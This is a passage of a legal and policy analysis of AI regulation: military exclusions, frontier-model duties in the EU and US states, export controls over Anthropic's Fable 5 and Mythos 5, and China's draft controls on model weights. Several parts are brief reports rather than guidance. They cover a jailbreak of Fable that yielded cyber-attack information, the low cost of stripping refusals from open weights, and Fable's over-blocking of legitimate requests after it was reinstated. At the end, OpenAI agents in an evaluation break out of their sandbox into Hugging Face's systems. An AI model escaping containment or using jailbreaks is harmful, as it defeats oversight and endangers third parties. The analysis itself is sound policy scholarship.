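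Vogiatzoglou concludes that companies serving both civil and military markets will have to develop at least two versions, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. That seems too strong, because an army can use software that meets the civil rules. The company needs another version only if the army wants something those rules prevent.

The exclusion matters most when software identifies individuals. The Act's high-risk rules require at least two competent people to separately confirm a remote facial recognition match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border control. No such rule applies to an army that attacks someone based on the same match. An Israeli intelligence officer said that in Gaza, one person spent about 20 seconds checking each name Lavender marked.

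### The Council of Europe's convention and the Defence Fund

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. The convention takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

The convention's defence exclusion is wider than the EU's because it covers all "matters relating to national defence", without the word "exclusively". Governments may also choose not to apply the convention to national security activities, but those activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights law. In the example, the convention would not cover the army's use of the software, but it would cover the border police's use unless their government invoked national security.

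Vogiatzoglou finds the national security exemption hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights, the Council of Europe's main treaty, contains no such exclusion. Someone whom an intelligence agency wrongly tracked with AI could therefore still go to the European Court of Human Rights, but they would have to rely on a general right, such as privacy, rather than a specific duty to test the software. The AI convention has no court of its own and no fines. Its parties report to one another on what they have done.

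The EU can set conditions on military AI when it pays for it, as it does through the European Defence Fund, which finances military research and development. The 2021 regulation that created the fund bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over selecting targets and deciding to attack in strikes against humans. The Commission screens proposals for ethical problems and can reject a project. It can also end a grant and reclaim the money if the recipient breaks its terms.

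The condition's wording limits its effect. A weapon may qualify if human control is possible, even if soldiers seldom exercise it. A drone that hunts tanks might not count as striking humans, although there are people inside the tanks. The condition also applies only to the funded project, so a member state can develop the weapon with its own money. Early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures remain eligible for funding. Still, the condition weakens the claim that the treaties prevent the EU from dealing with autonomous weapons at all. The treaties make it difficult for the EU to regulate its members' armies, but the EU can still choose what to fund.

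### The EU's duties on powerful models

The same general-purpose model may answer a student's chemistry question and help somebody plan an attack, so the AI Act also regulates the model itself. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could seriously harm public health, safety or society. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk.

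Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act's preamble, though not its articles, names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including the possibility that a model makes such weapons easier to develop, as well as offensive cyber capabilities. A code of practice from July 2025 commits signatories to assess both kinds of risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The code gives signatories a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act, but signing it does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

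Engineers often estimate training computation by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. Meta trained Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is almost four times the EU threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese open-weight model when it appeared in December 2024, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, one-third of the threshold. Computation is a convenient measure because developers can estimate it before training begins, but an efficient developer can build a capable model and stay under the limit. The Commission's power to designate models partly solves this problem.

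Developers of free and open-source models don't have to give regulators and business customers the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires, unless the model poses systemic risk. A developer may still publish the weights of a model with systemic risk, but it has to assess the risks of doing so, and it has no way to supervise what people do with the copies.

Under Commission guidelines from 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computation used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computation, so a group that strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and shares the result online would usually have no duties under these rules.

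The model duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers of older models, including Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It alone supervises these models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. It can fine model developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much more useful against a hosted model, which the provider can switch off, than against an open-weight one.

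The military exclusion in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act mentions AI systems but not models, so it is unclear whether a developer that sold a general-purpose model only to an army would be exempt from the Act's duties for such models. This rarely matters in practice because nearly all of the most powerful models have civilian customers.

### California, New York and Illinois

The American laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, so Llama 3.1 falls well below it. The main duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those that also had annual revenue above $500 million. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three states define catastrophic risk almost identically.

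| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold for the main duties** | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| **Weapons risks** | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear; offensive cyber | Expert-level help with the same four types of weapon; cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight | Same as California | Same as California |
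| **Main duties** | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model | Similar to California | Similar to California, plus a yearly independent audit |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
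| **Start** | August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model that escapes control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

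This definition treats biological and cyber weapons differently. It covers the risk from a model that helps a scientist create a virus, even if the scientist supervises every step, but may not cover the risk from a model that attacks a power grid under a hacker's close supervision, even if the damage is the same. The Russian espionage group that Anthropic investigated would be a borderline case, since its operator intervened mainly to refine the workflows. Help with conventional weapons, such as the rocket guidance code from Yemen, falls outside the definition.

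The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore defend itself by citing a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not by citing a competitor's model that gives them.

The laws leave most decisions about risk to the developer. A large developer must write and follow a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies and how it protects unreleased weights. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. California also requires regular summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally. But the law sets no level of risk above which a company may not release a model. A California State Assembly committee analysis called this "a very light-touch approach". The law replaced a stricter bill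 that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

California's definition of deploying a model includes making it available for modification and copying, so publishing a model's weights counts as deployment. Publication remains legal, but an open-weight developer has the same duties as the provider of a hosted model.

Only California's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, and only large developers are liable for it. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that trained a model above the threshold would have to publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but would face no civil penalty for failing to. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.005% of revenue. The EU's maximum for the same company would be about $600 million.

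Amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 cut the maximum penalties under New York's RAISE Act by 90%, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for any after that, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. New York relies more on supervision. It is creating a developer-funded office in its Department of Financial Services to enforce the law and issue rules, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The final text has no audit requirement, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

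Illinois has gone furthest in checking compliance. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor may have no financial interest in the company and gets access to unredacted documents. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The audit could expose a company that ignores its own framework, but if a company followed a weak framework, the auditor would have to record that it complied.

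The incident rules are also narrow. In California and Illinois, a company must report the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a leading model's weights but had not yet used them to hurt anyone, the company would not have to report the theft under this rule. The Senate's defence bill would require large AI contractors to report the theft of weights even if nobody was hurt.

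### Why a stranger's misuse counts and an army's use does not

Under these laws, a developer has to consider whether a stranger could use its model to make a nerve agent, but the AI Act does not apply when a European army uses the same model to choose targets. All three American laws exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from catastrophic risk, and the New York State Senate text has the same wording as California's. Claude's work in Maven therefore falls outside the definition as long as it is lawful, regardless of how many people the strikes kill. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so the Pentagon could in principle override part of it by agreement with a supplier. The American exclusion does not extend to foreign governments, so a developer's assessment should cover hacking by the Russian military but not by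 the American military.

It is reasonable to treat the two cases differently. An army has commanders, military lawyers and a parliament or congress above it, and international humanitarian law applies to its attacks. Someone planning a biological attack has no such oversight, and the developer may be the only identifiable party able to stop them in time, so it makes sense to place the duty on the developer.

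Civil product rules also fit weapons badly. The AI Act's high-risk rules are meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, but weapons are built to injure people or destroy things, so a civil regulator cannot judge a missile's safety the way it judges a medical scanner's. Some of the Act's duties, such as registering many high-risk systems in an EU database, would reveal military secrets. In the United States, the Constitution already prevents states from regulating the federal government's military operations, so much of the military exclusion in state AI laws only restates an existing limit.

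These reasons support separate rules for armies, but the existing military rules require less than the civil ones. From December 2027, the supplier of the border police's software must have documented its data, tested its accuracy and built in logs. The army that bought the same software earlier may have done all this, or may have decided that software that only recommends targets needs no legal review. International humanitarian law does not set error rates for software or require an army to keep the records that an investigator would need.

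The case for the exclusion is weakest for national security inside a country's own borders. International humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, so it does not protect a citizen watched by an intelligence agency in peacetime. Data protection law partly fills this gap because, as Vogiatzoglou explains, it still applies if the agency's data originally came from a private company such as an internet provider. However, it has no equivalent of the AI Act's full set of requirements for high-risk systems. The EU's lawmakers could have excluded weapons and military operations while keeping basic duties of testing and record-keeping for domestic surveillance, with security-cleared inspectors. But Article 4(2) would have made such duties legally contentious, and the member states, whose votes were needed to pass the Act, wanted the broad exclusion.

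## Government power over the release of a model

The European and American civil laws let developers decide when to release a model, although the European Commission can later restrict it or have it withdrawn. In June 2026, the US government intervened much more abruptly by ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company shut both down worldwide within hours. The order relied on export controls, which were written mainly for physical goods such as machine tools and computer chips.

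### How export controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the main American system for controlling dual-use exports. Its Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. E-mailing a technical drawing abroad can therefore be an export. The bureau publishes a control list with a code for each type of item. An exporter checks the code against the destination, the customer and the intended use to find out whether it needs a licence. A machine that needs no licence for Canada may need one for China. The bureau can fine a company that exports without a required licence, and anyone who does so wilfully risks up to 20 years in prison.

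An export can also take place inside the United States. If a company in California gives controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a temporary work visa, the law treats this as an export to India. Lawyers call it a deemed export. The rule does not apply to permanent residents.

The bureau can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment when particular customers in China might be involved in weapons of mass destruction. It does not publish them, though public restrictions often follow.

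The regulations generally do not apply to "published" software and technology, meaning material that anyone can freely obtain. Once a developer has put a model's weights online for everyone, people can normally send them abroad without a licence.

### Encryption and the right to publish code

Until late 1996, the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a licence from the State Department. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. The federal government investigated him for three years before dropping the case in 1996. The export rules did not cover printed books, so in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned PGP's source code from books and rebuilt the program.

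Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, and the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish it. He challenged the rules in court in 1995. In 1999, two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel ruled in his favour. They held that his source code was protected speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning that people needed official permission before they could publish. They objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that courts could do little to supervise them. The appeals court then withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before that panel had decided. Another appeals court agreed that year that source code is protected speech, but it did not strike down the controls.

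A later dispute over files for 3-D printed guns followed a similar pattern. After years of litigation, the government argued that the claims against it were moot because the State Department no longer regulated the files, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023).

Model weights have a weaker claim to be speech than Bernstein's program did. Cryptographers read source code to learn one another's ideas, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. The panel's objection to unlimited official discretion would still apply to a licensing system for models, at least if a court considered the weights or the model's answers speech.

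### Early policy on model weights

In October 2023, President Biden asked the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, published its findings in July 2024. The report focused on marginal risk, the danger that open weights add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. The agency found that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but recommended that the government monitor the most capable models and prepare to act if the risks grew.

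In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (Mondaq, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, 2025). The department would normally have refused licences for countries not on a favoured list. The rule was partly meant to keep the models away from people developing chemical or biological weapons or planning cyber attacks, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*.

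Published weights were exempt. Anyone can download them, so a licence could not control who has them. The rule also exempted closed models trained with less computation than the most powerful published one. If a developer published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a competitor's closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer need a licence, even if it were better at designing pathogens.

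The Trump administration did not enforce the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it, saying the rule would have stifled innovation. The formal rescission took effect only on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), though many accounts treat the announcement as the end of the rule. The rule's code for model weights was therefore still in the regulations during the Anthropic dispute, although Commerce did not rely on it.

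### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations an earlier model, Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. The White House responded on 2 June with an executive order on advanced AI. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the order's process. Government agencies develop a classified benchmark for a model's cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, uses the benchmark to decide whether the model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model before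 the public does.

The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but very helpful to someone designing a pathogen might not qualify. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot check which models should qualify.

Participation is voluntary. The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* concluded that the government had no veto and that developers would keep control over release timing. That was correct about the order, but ten days later the Commerce Department used a different law.

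### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 case

Anthropic released Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June. Its safeguards sent certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model without some of those safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to invited organisations for defensive security work.

The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, whose publisher discloses a tie to Amazon's board, researchers at Amazon used Fable to obtain information about how to conduct a cyber attack. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version as told by David Sacks, formerly the White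 House's chief adviser on AI, who said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model.

Anthropic described the technique as asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to reduce the danger, but the public evidence is not enough to tell. A defender would also ask the model to repair software, so the answer depends on whether Fable went on to produce a working attack that other models could not.

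On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Department of Commerce. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter and explains that it required a licence to send the models out of the country or release them to any foreign national, including one inside the United States. The requirement also covered releases to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not explain the security concern in detail.

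Commerce had not ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably tell users apart by nationality. An e-mail address and a credit card do not prove citizenship, and, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out, a business customer's internal tools may send requests to Claude automatically on behalf of staff from many countries. The programmer Simon Willison, whose script sent Fable a greeting about once a minute, recorded the first failure at 9:59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived (Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*).

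Nobody outside the talks knows exactly what Anthropic had to do to get the models back. On 26 June, Commerce allowed it to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable remained unavailable, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This made some sense because Commerce knew who would be using Mythos, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable.

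Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in return to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. The public regained access to Fable on 1 July, after 19 days without it.

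The new version of Fable passed more cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Within days, users complained that it blocked basic biology questions and ordinary coding tasks, and Anthropic said it would try to distinguish misuse from legitimate requests more accurately. This is difficult because misuse is rare. If 100 of 100,000 requests are malicious, a filter that blocks 95% of those and 2% of the rest will stop 95 malicious requests and 1,998 legitimate ones. About 95% of the requests it blocks are therefore legitimate.

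Anthropic also said it would give the government new models to test before release. It planned a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating the severity of jailbreaks, and a shared procedure for responding to them. Such a scale might have helped in June, when the company and the government could not agree whether they were dealing with a minor flaw or a cyber weapon.

### Does using a hosted model count as an export?

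When someone in Paris asks Fable a question, they receive an answer, but the model's weights stay on servers controlled by Anthropic and its partners. This makes it hard to say what the company has exported. The Commerce Department had earlier advised that export regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power through the cloud, because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology.

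The case for a deemed export to foreigners inside the United States is also weak. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release, because the technology has not been revealed. Harvard Law Review adds a comparison with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The regulations exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

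Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But this argument would better support limits on unusually large numbers of requests than treating each answer as a release. Someone who asks a model for help with a tax return has not obtained its abilities, even if millions of such answers could train another model.

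Rozenshtein argues for another theory, that some answers could themselves be controlled "technology" if they provide information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyber attacks. Giving such an answer to a foreign user could then be an export. This theory seems sounder, but it would justify blocking only those answers. To justify a ban on all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop them, which the two sides disputed.

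The letter's ban was also broader than the section of the regulations Commerce cited. That section covers military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the ban applied equally to a Canadian lawyer. The regulations already restrict services that Americans knowingly provide to such military-intelligence agencies, so an order barring only those agencies would have had a stronger legal basis. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. That law might support controlling the model, but it does not establish that using the model remotely is an export.

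Export law fits the weights best, but controlling them would have affected hardly any of Anthropic's users. It would mainly have affected foreign employees with direct access to the weights, possibly including researchers Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak.

No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company whose Canadian developers had lost access, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web (2026)). It argued that no existing export classification covers access to a hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Future challengers would have to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, because Congress exempted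 export-control decisions from most of the ordinary court review of government agencies.

Congress could settle the question by changing the law. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology, but the bill has not become law. The Commerce Department nevertheless adopted a rule on remote access to chips in November. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small number for a company training a leading model.

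The November rule is easier to defend than the Fable letter because it is based on a physical export of chips and attaches conditions to their use. But WilmerHale doubts that existing law authorises all of it, and notes that the bureau itself had pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. The rule leaves open whether a foreigner's question to a hosted model counts as an export.

### Voluntary review after the Fable case

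OpenAI had planned to make its new model, GPT-5.6, generally available on 26 June. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners and told officials who the partners were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July, the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report cited in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but the Commerce Department had just shut down a competitor's models after the competitor refused a request.

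In early August, the White House finished the voluntary framework required by the June order and showed it to a small number of companies. It decided not to publish the text, which was still secret on 13 October (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*). Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, which involves officials from several agencies, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it.

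The framework excludes open models and expressly does not restrict them once their developers have released them. The exclusion may not last, as Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering extending the framework to open weights. If the review is meant to find dangers before a release, the case for applying it is stronger for open models than for hosted ones, which a developer can still fix or withdraw afterwards. Supporters of the exclusion worry about market power. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks the administration fears an oligopoly of closed AI companies more than competition from Chinese models.

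Critics from different political camps call the result a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the export controls are an implicit threat to every developer. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute expects something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach (Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*). Smaller and open-source developers fear that a framework discussed with a few large companies will entrench those companies, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

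The administration did not technically break its own order. The clause against licensing only prevents officials from using the order to create a licence requirement, and Commerce relied on export law instead. This distinction makes little practical difference to a developer. It can decline the voluntary review, but it now knows that Commerce may send a letter the day after release, with no published test the developer could have passed beforehand.

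There are reasonable arguments for such a power. If a model gave thousands of people a working cyber weapon, the government could not wait months for public consultation and might have to keep details of the vulnerability secret. A temporary suspension is also far less damaging than a permanent ban. Even Amodei had argued in an essay that month that the government should be able to block a model that independent assessors find unacceptably dangerous, though he also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

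The June letter offered no such protection. Commerce published no criteria, named no independent assessor and reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar cyber abilities. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court over the supply-chain-risk designations, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the new restriction. None of this proves that Commerce acted out of hostility, and there was a real jailbreak, but the secrecy makes it impossible to tell whether the restriction was a justified emergency measure or retaliation. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the shutdown also harmed security by taking the models away from defenders who were using them to find and fix flaws.

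A better power would still allow an immediate suspension but require a written explanation to the company, an independent test within days and a quick appeal to a judge. It could also let the government restrict only some uses of a model. Fable already sent some cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8, so the government could have required it to send all of them. A jailbreak might have defeated this restriction too, but Anthropic would have had a specific weakness to fix, and people could have kept using Fable for everything else.

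The government's practical power over Anthropic was greater than its legal authority. Anthropic obeyed the order within hours, although it objected and lawyers doubted the order's legal basis. Disobeying could have led to prosecution, and a long dispute could have disrupted the company's plans to go public. Anthropic was also able to shut off access to Fable, which it could not have done if it had published the model's weights.

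Federal policy has since relied on voluntary promises. On 3 December, the White House and the signatories of a separate AI accord, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, agreed on dates for internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. The published milestones do not include government approval of releases.

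### China's draft controls on weights

China is considering almost the opposite approach. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to a catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top 10 on measures such as performance or usage.

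According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached the computation threshold by 20 October, and the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Four models since mid-2024 had passed 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A model can have many parameters but need relatively little computation if it uses only a small part of them for each token, as DeepSeek-V3 and many other Chinese models do. For example, training a model with 2.4 trillion parameters that uses 60 billion for each token on 40 trillion tokens would take 6 × 60 billion × 40 trillion, or about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about one-seventh of the computation threshold, but the model would need a licence because of its size. A developer could avoid the size limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, but the rule would still apply if the model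 placed in the top 10.

The draft would not cover weights that are already public, which gives developers a reason to publish before the rule takes effect. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the government promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for later releases of open-source technology. Even an automatic licence could give officials advance notice of a release. According to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026), the restrictions would not apply to use through a website, an app or a programming interface.

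| Measure | Foreign use of a hosted model | Publishing a model's weights | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule of January 2025 | Not covered | Exempt | Formally rescinded |
| US letter of 12 June 2026 | Licence required for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic had not published them | Lifted on 30 June |
| US framework of August 2026 | Voluntary review before release | Excluded | Finished but unpublished |
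| China's draft of October 2026 | Not covered | Licence required above the thresholds, possibly automatic | Proposal, with temporary registration in force |

The proposal would also ban some exports outright. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the banned exports include AI that writes malicious code and changes it to avoid detection, if the AI meets set thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also include models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive category of information. Dual-use coding models may be hard to classify under these rules.

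China does not yet impose these limits on open weights. The public comment period closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the catalogue as a proposal on 3 December. Since 16 October, however, companies have had to register certain exports of the listed technologies in advance, including licences for foreigners to use them. The form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may be aimed at open-source releases, but it is unclear whether a developer must register before posting weights online.

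Some Chinese developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models and that Alibaba introduced the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Alibaba may also have had a commercial motive, since it is easier to charge for a model that customers cannot download.

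American officials have considered restricting Chinese open models. Their options include requiring American companies that host the models to accept liability for security breaches, and putting the developers on the Entity List, which restricts dealings with named foreign organisations. They have also discussed an official warning against using the models.

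## Forms of release and the control each leaves with the developer

Anthropic was able to shut down Fable 5 quickly only because of how it had released the model. Since 2019, developers have been experimenting with several forms of release, from access for selected users to open weights.

### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text in plausible English. The company worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and OpenAI published the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Before the full release, it gave larger versions to a few research groups under legal agreements so that they could study misuse and ways of detecting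 machine-written text.

The delay lost much of its effect in August, when two Brown University graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. In November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics concluded that the company had exaggerated the danger, but no one could tell from the smaller versions what people would do with the full one.

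OpenAI could have stopped the release after any stage if researchers had found serious misuse, but it could not have taken back the versions people had already downloaded.

### What a developer can still do after release

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes earlier research that treats release as a gradient from fully closed to fully open. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the critical boundary at the point where anyone can download the weights, because nobody can reverse that step.

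| Form of release | Monitor use | Refuse requests | Suspend a user | Repair a fault | Withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted model for selected users | Yes, unless privacy terms prevent it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy on a selected customer's system | Usually not | Only through training | Only with the customer's help | Only if the customer installs a new version | Only through the contract or a court |
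| Public hosted model | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the user may open another account | Yes | Yes |
| Open weights | No | Only until someone removes the safeguards | No | Only where people choose to replace their copy | No |

When only employees use a model, the developer has all five forms of control over them, but it also has to control the model itself. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the incident showed that a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, is not enough to contain a highly capable model. The company now thinks developers should train such models without live internet access.

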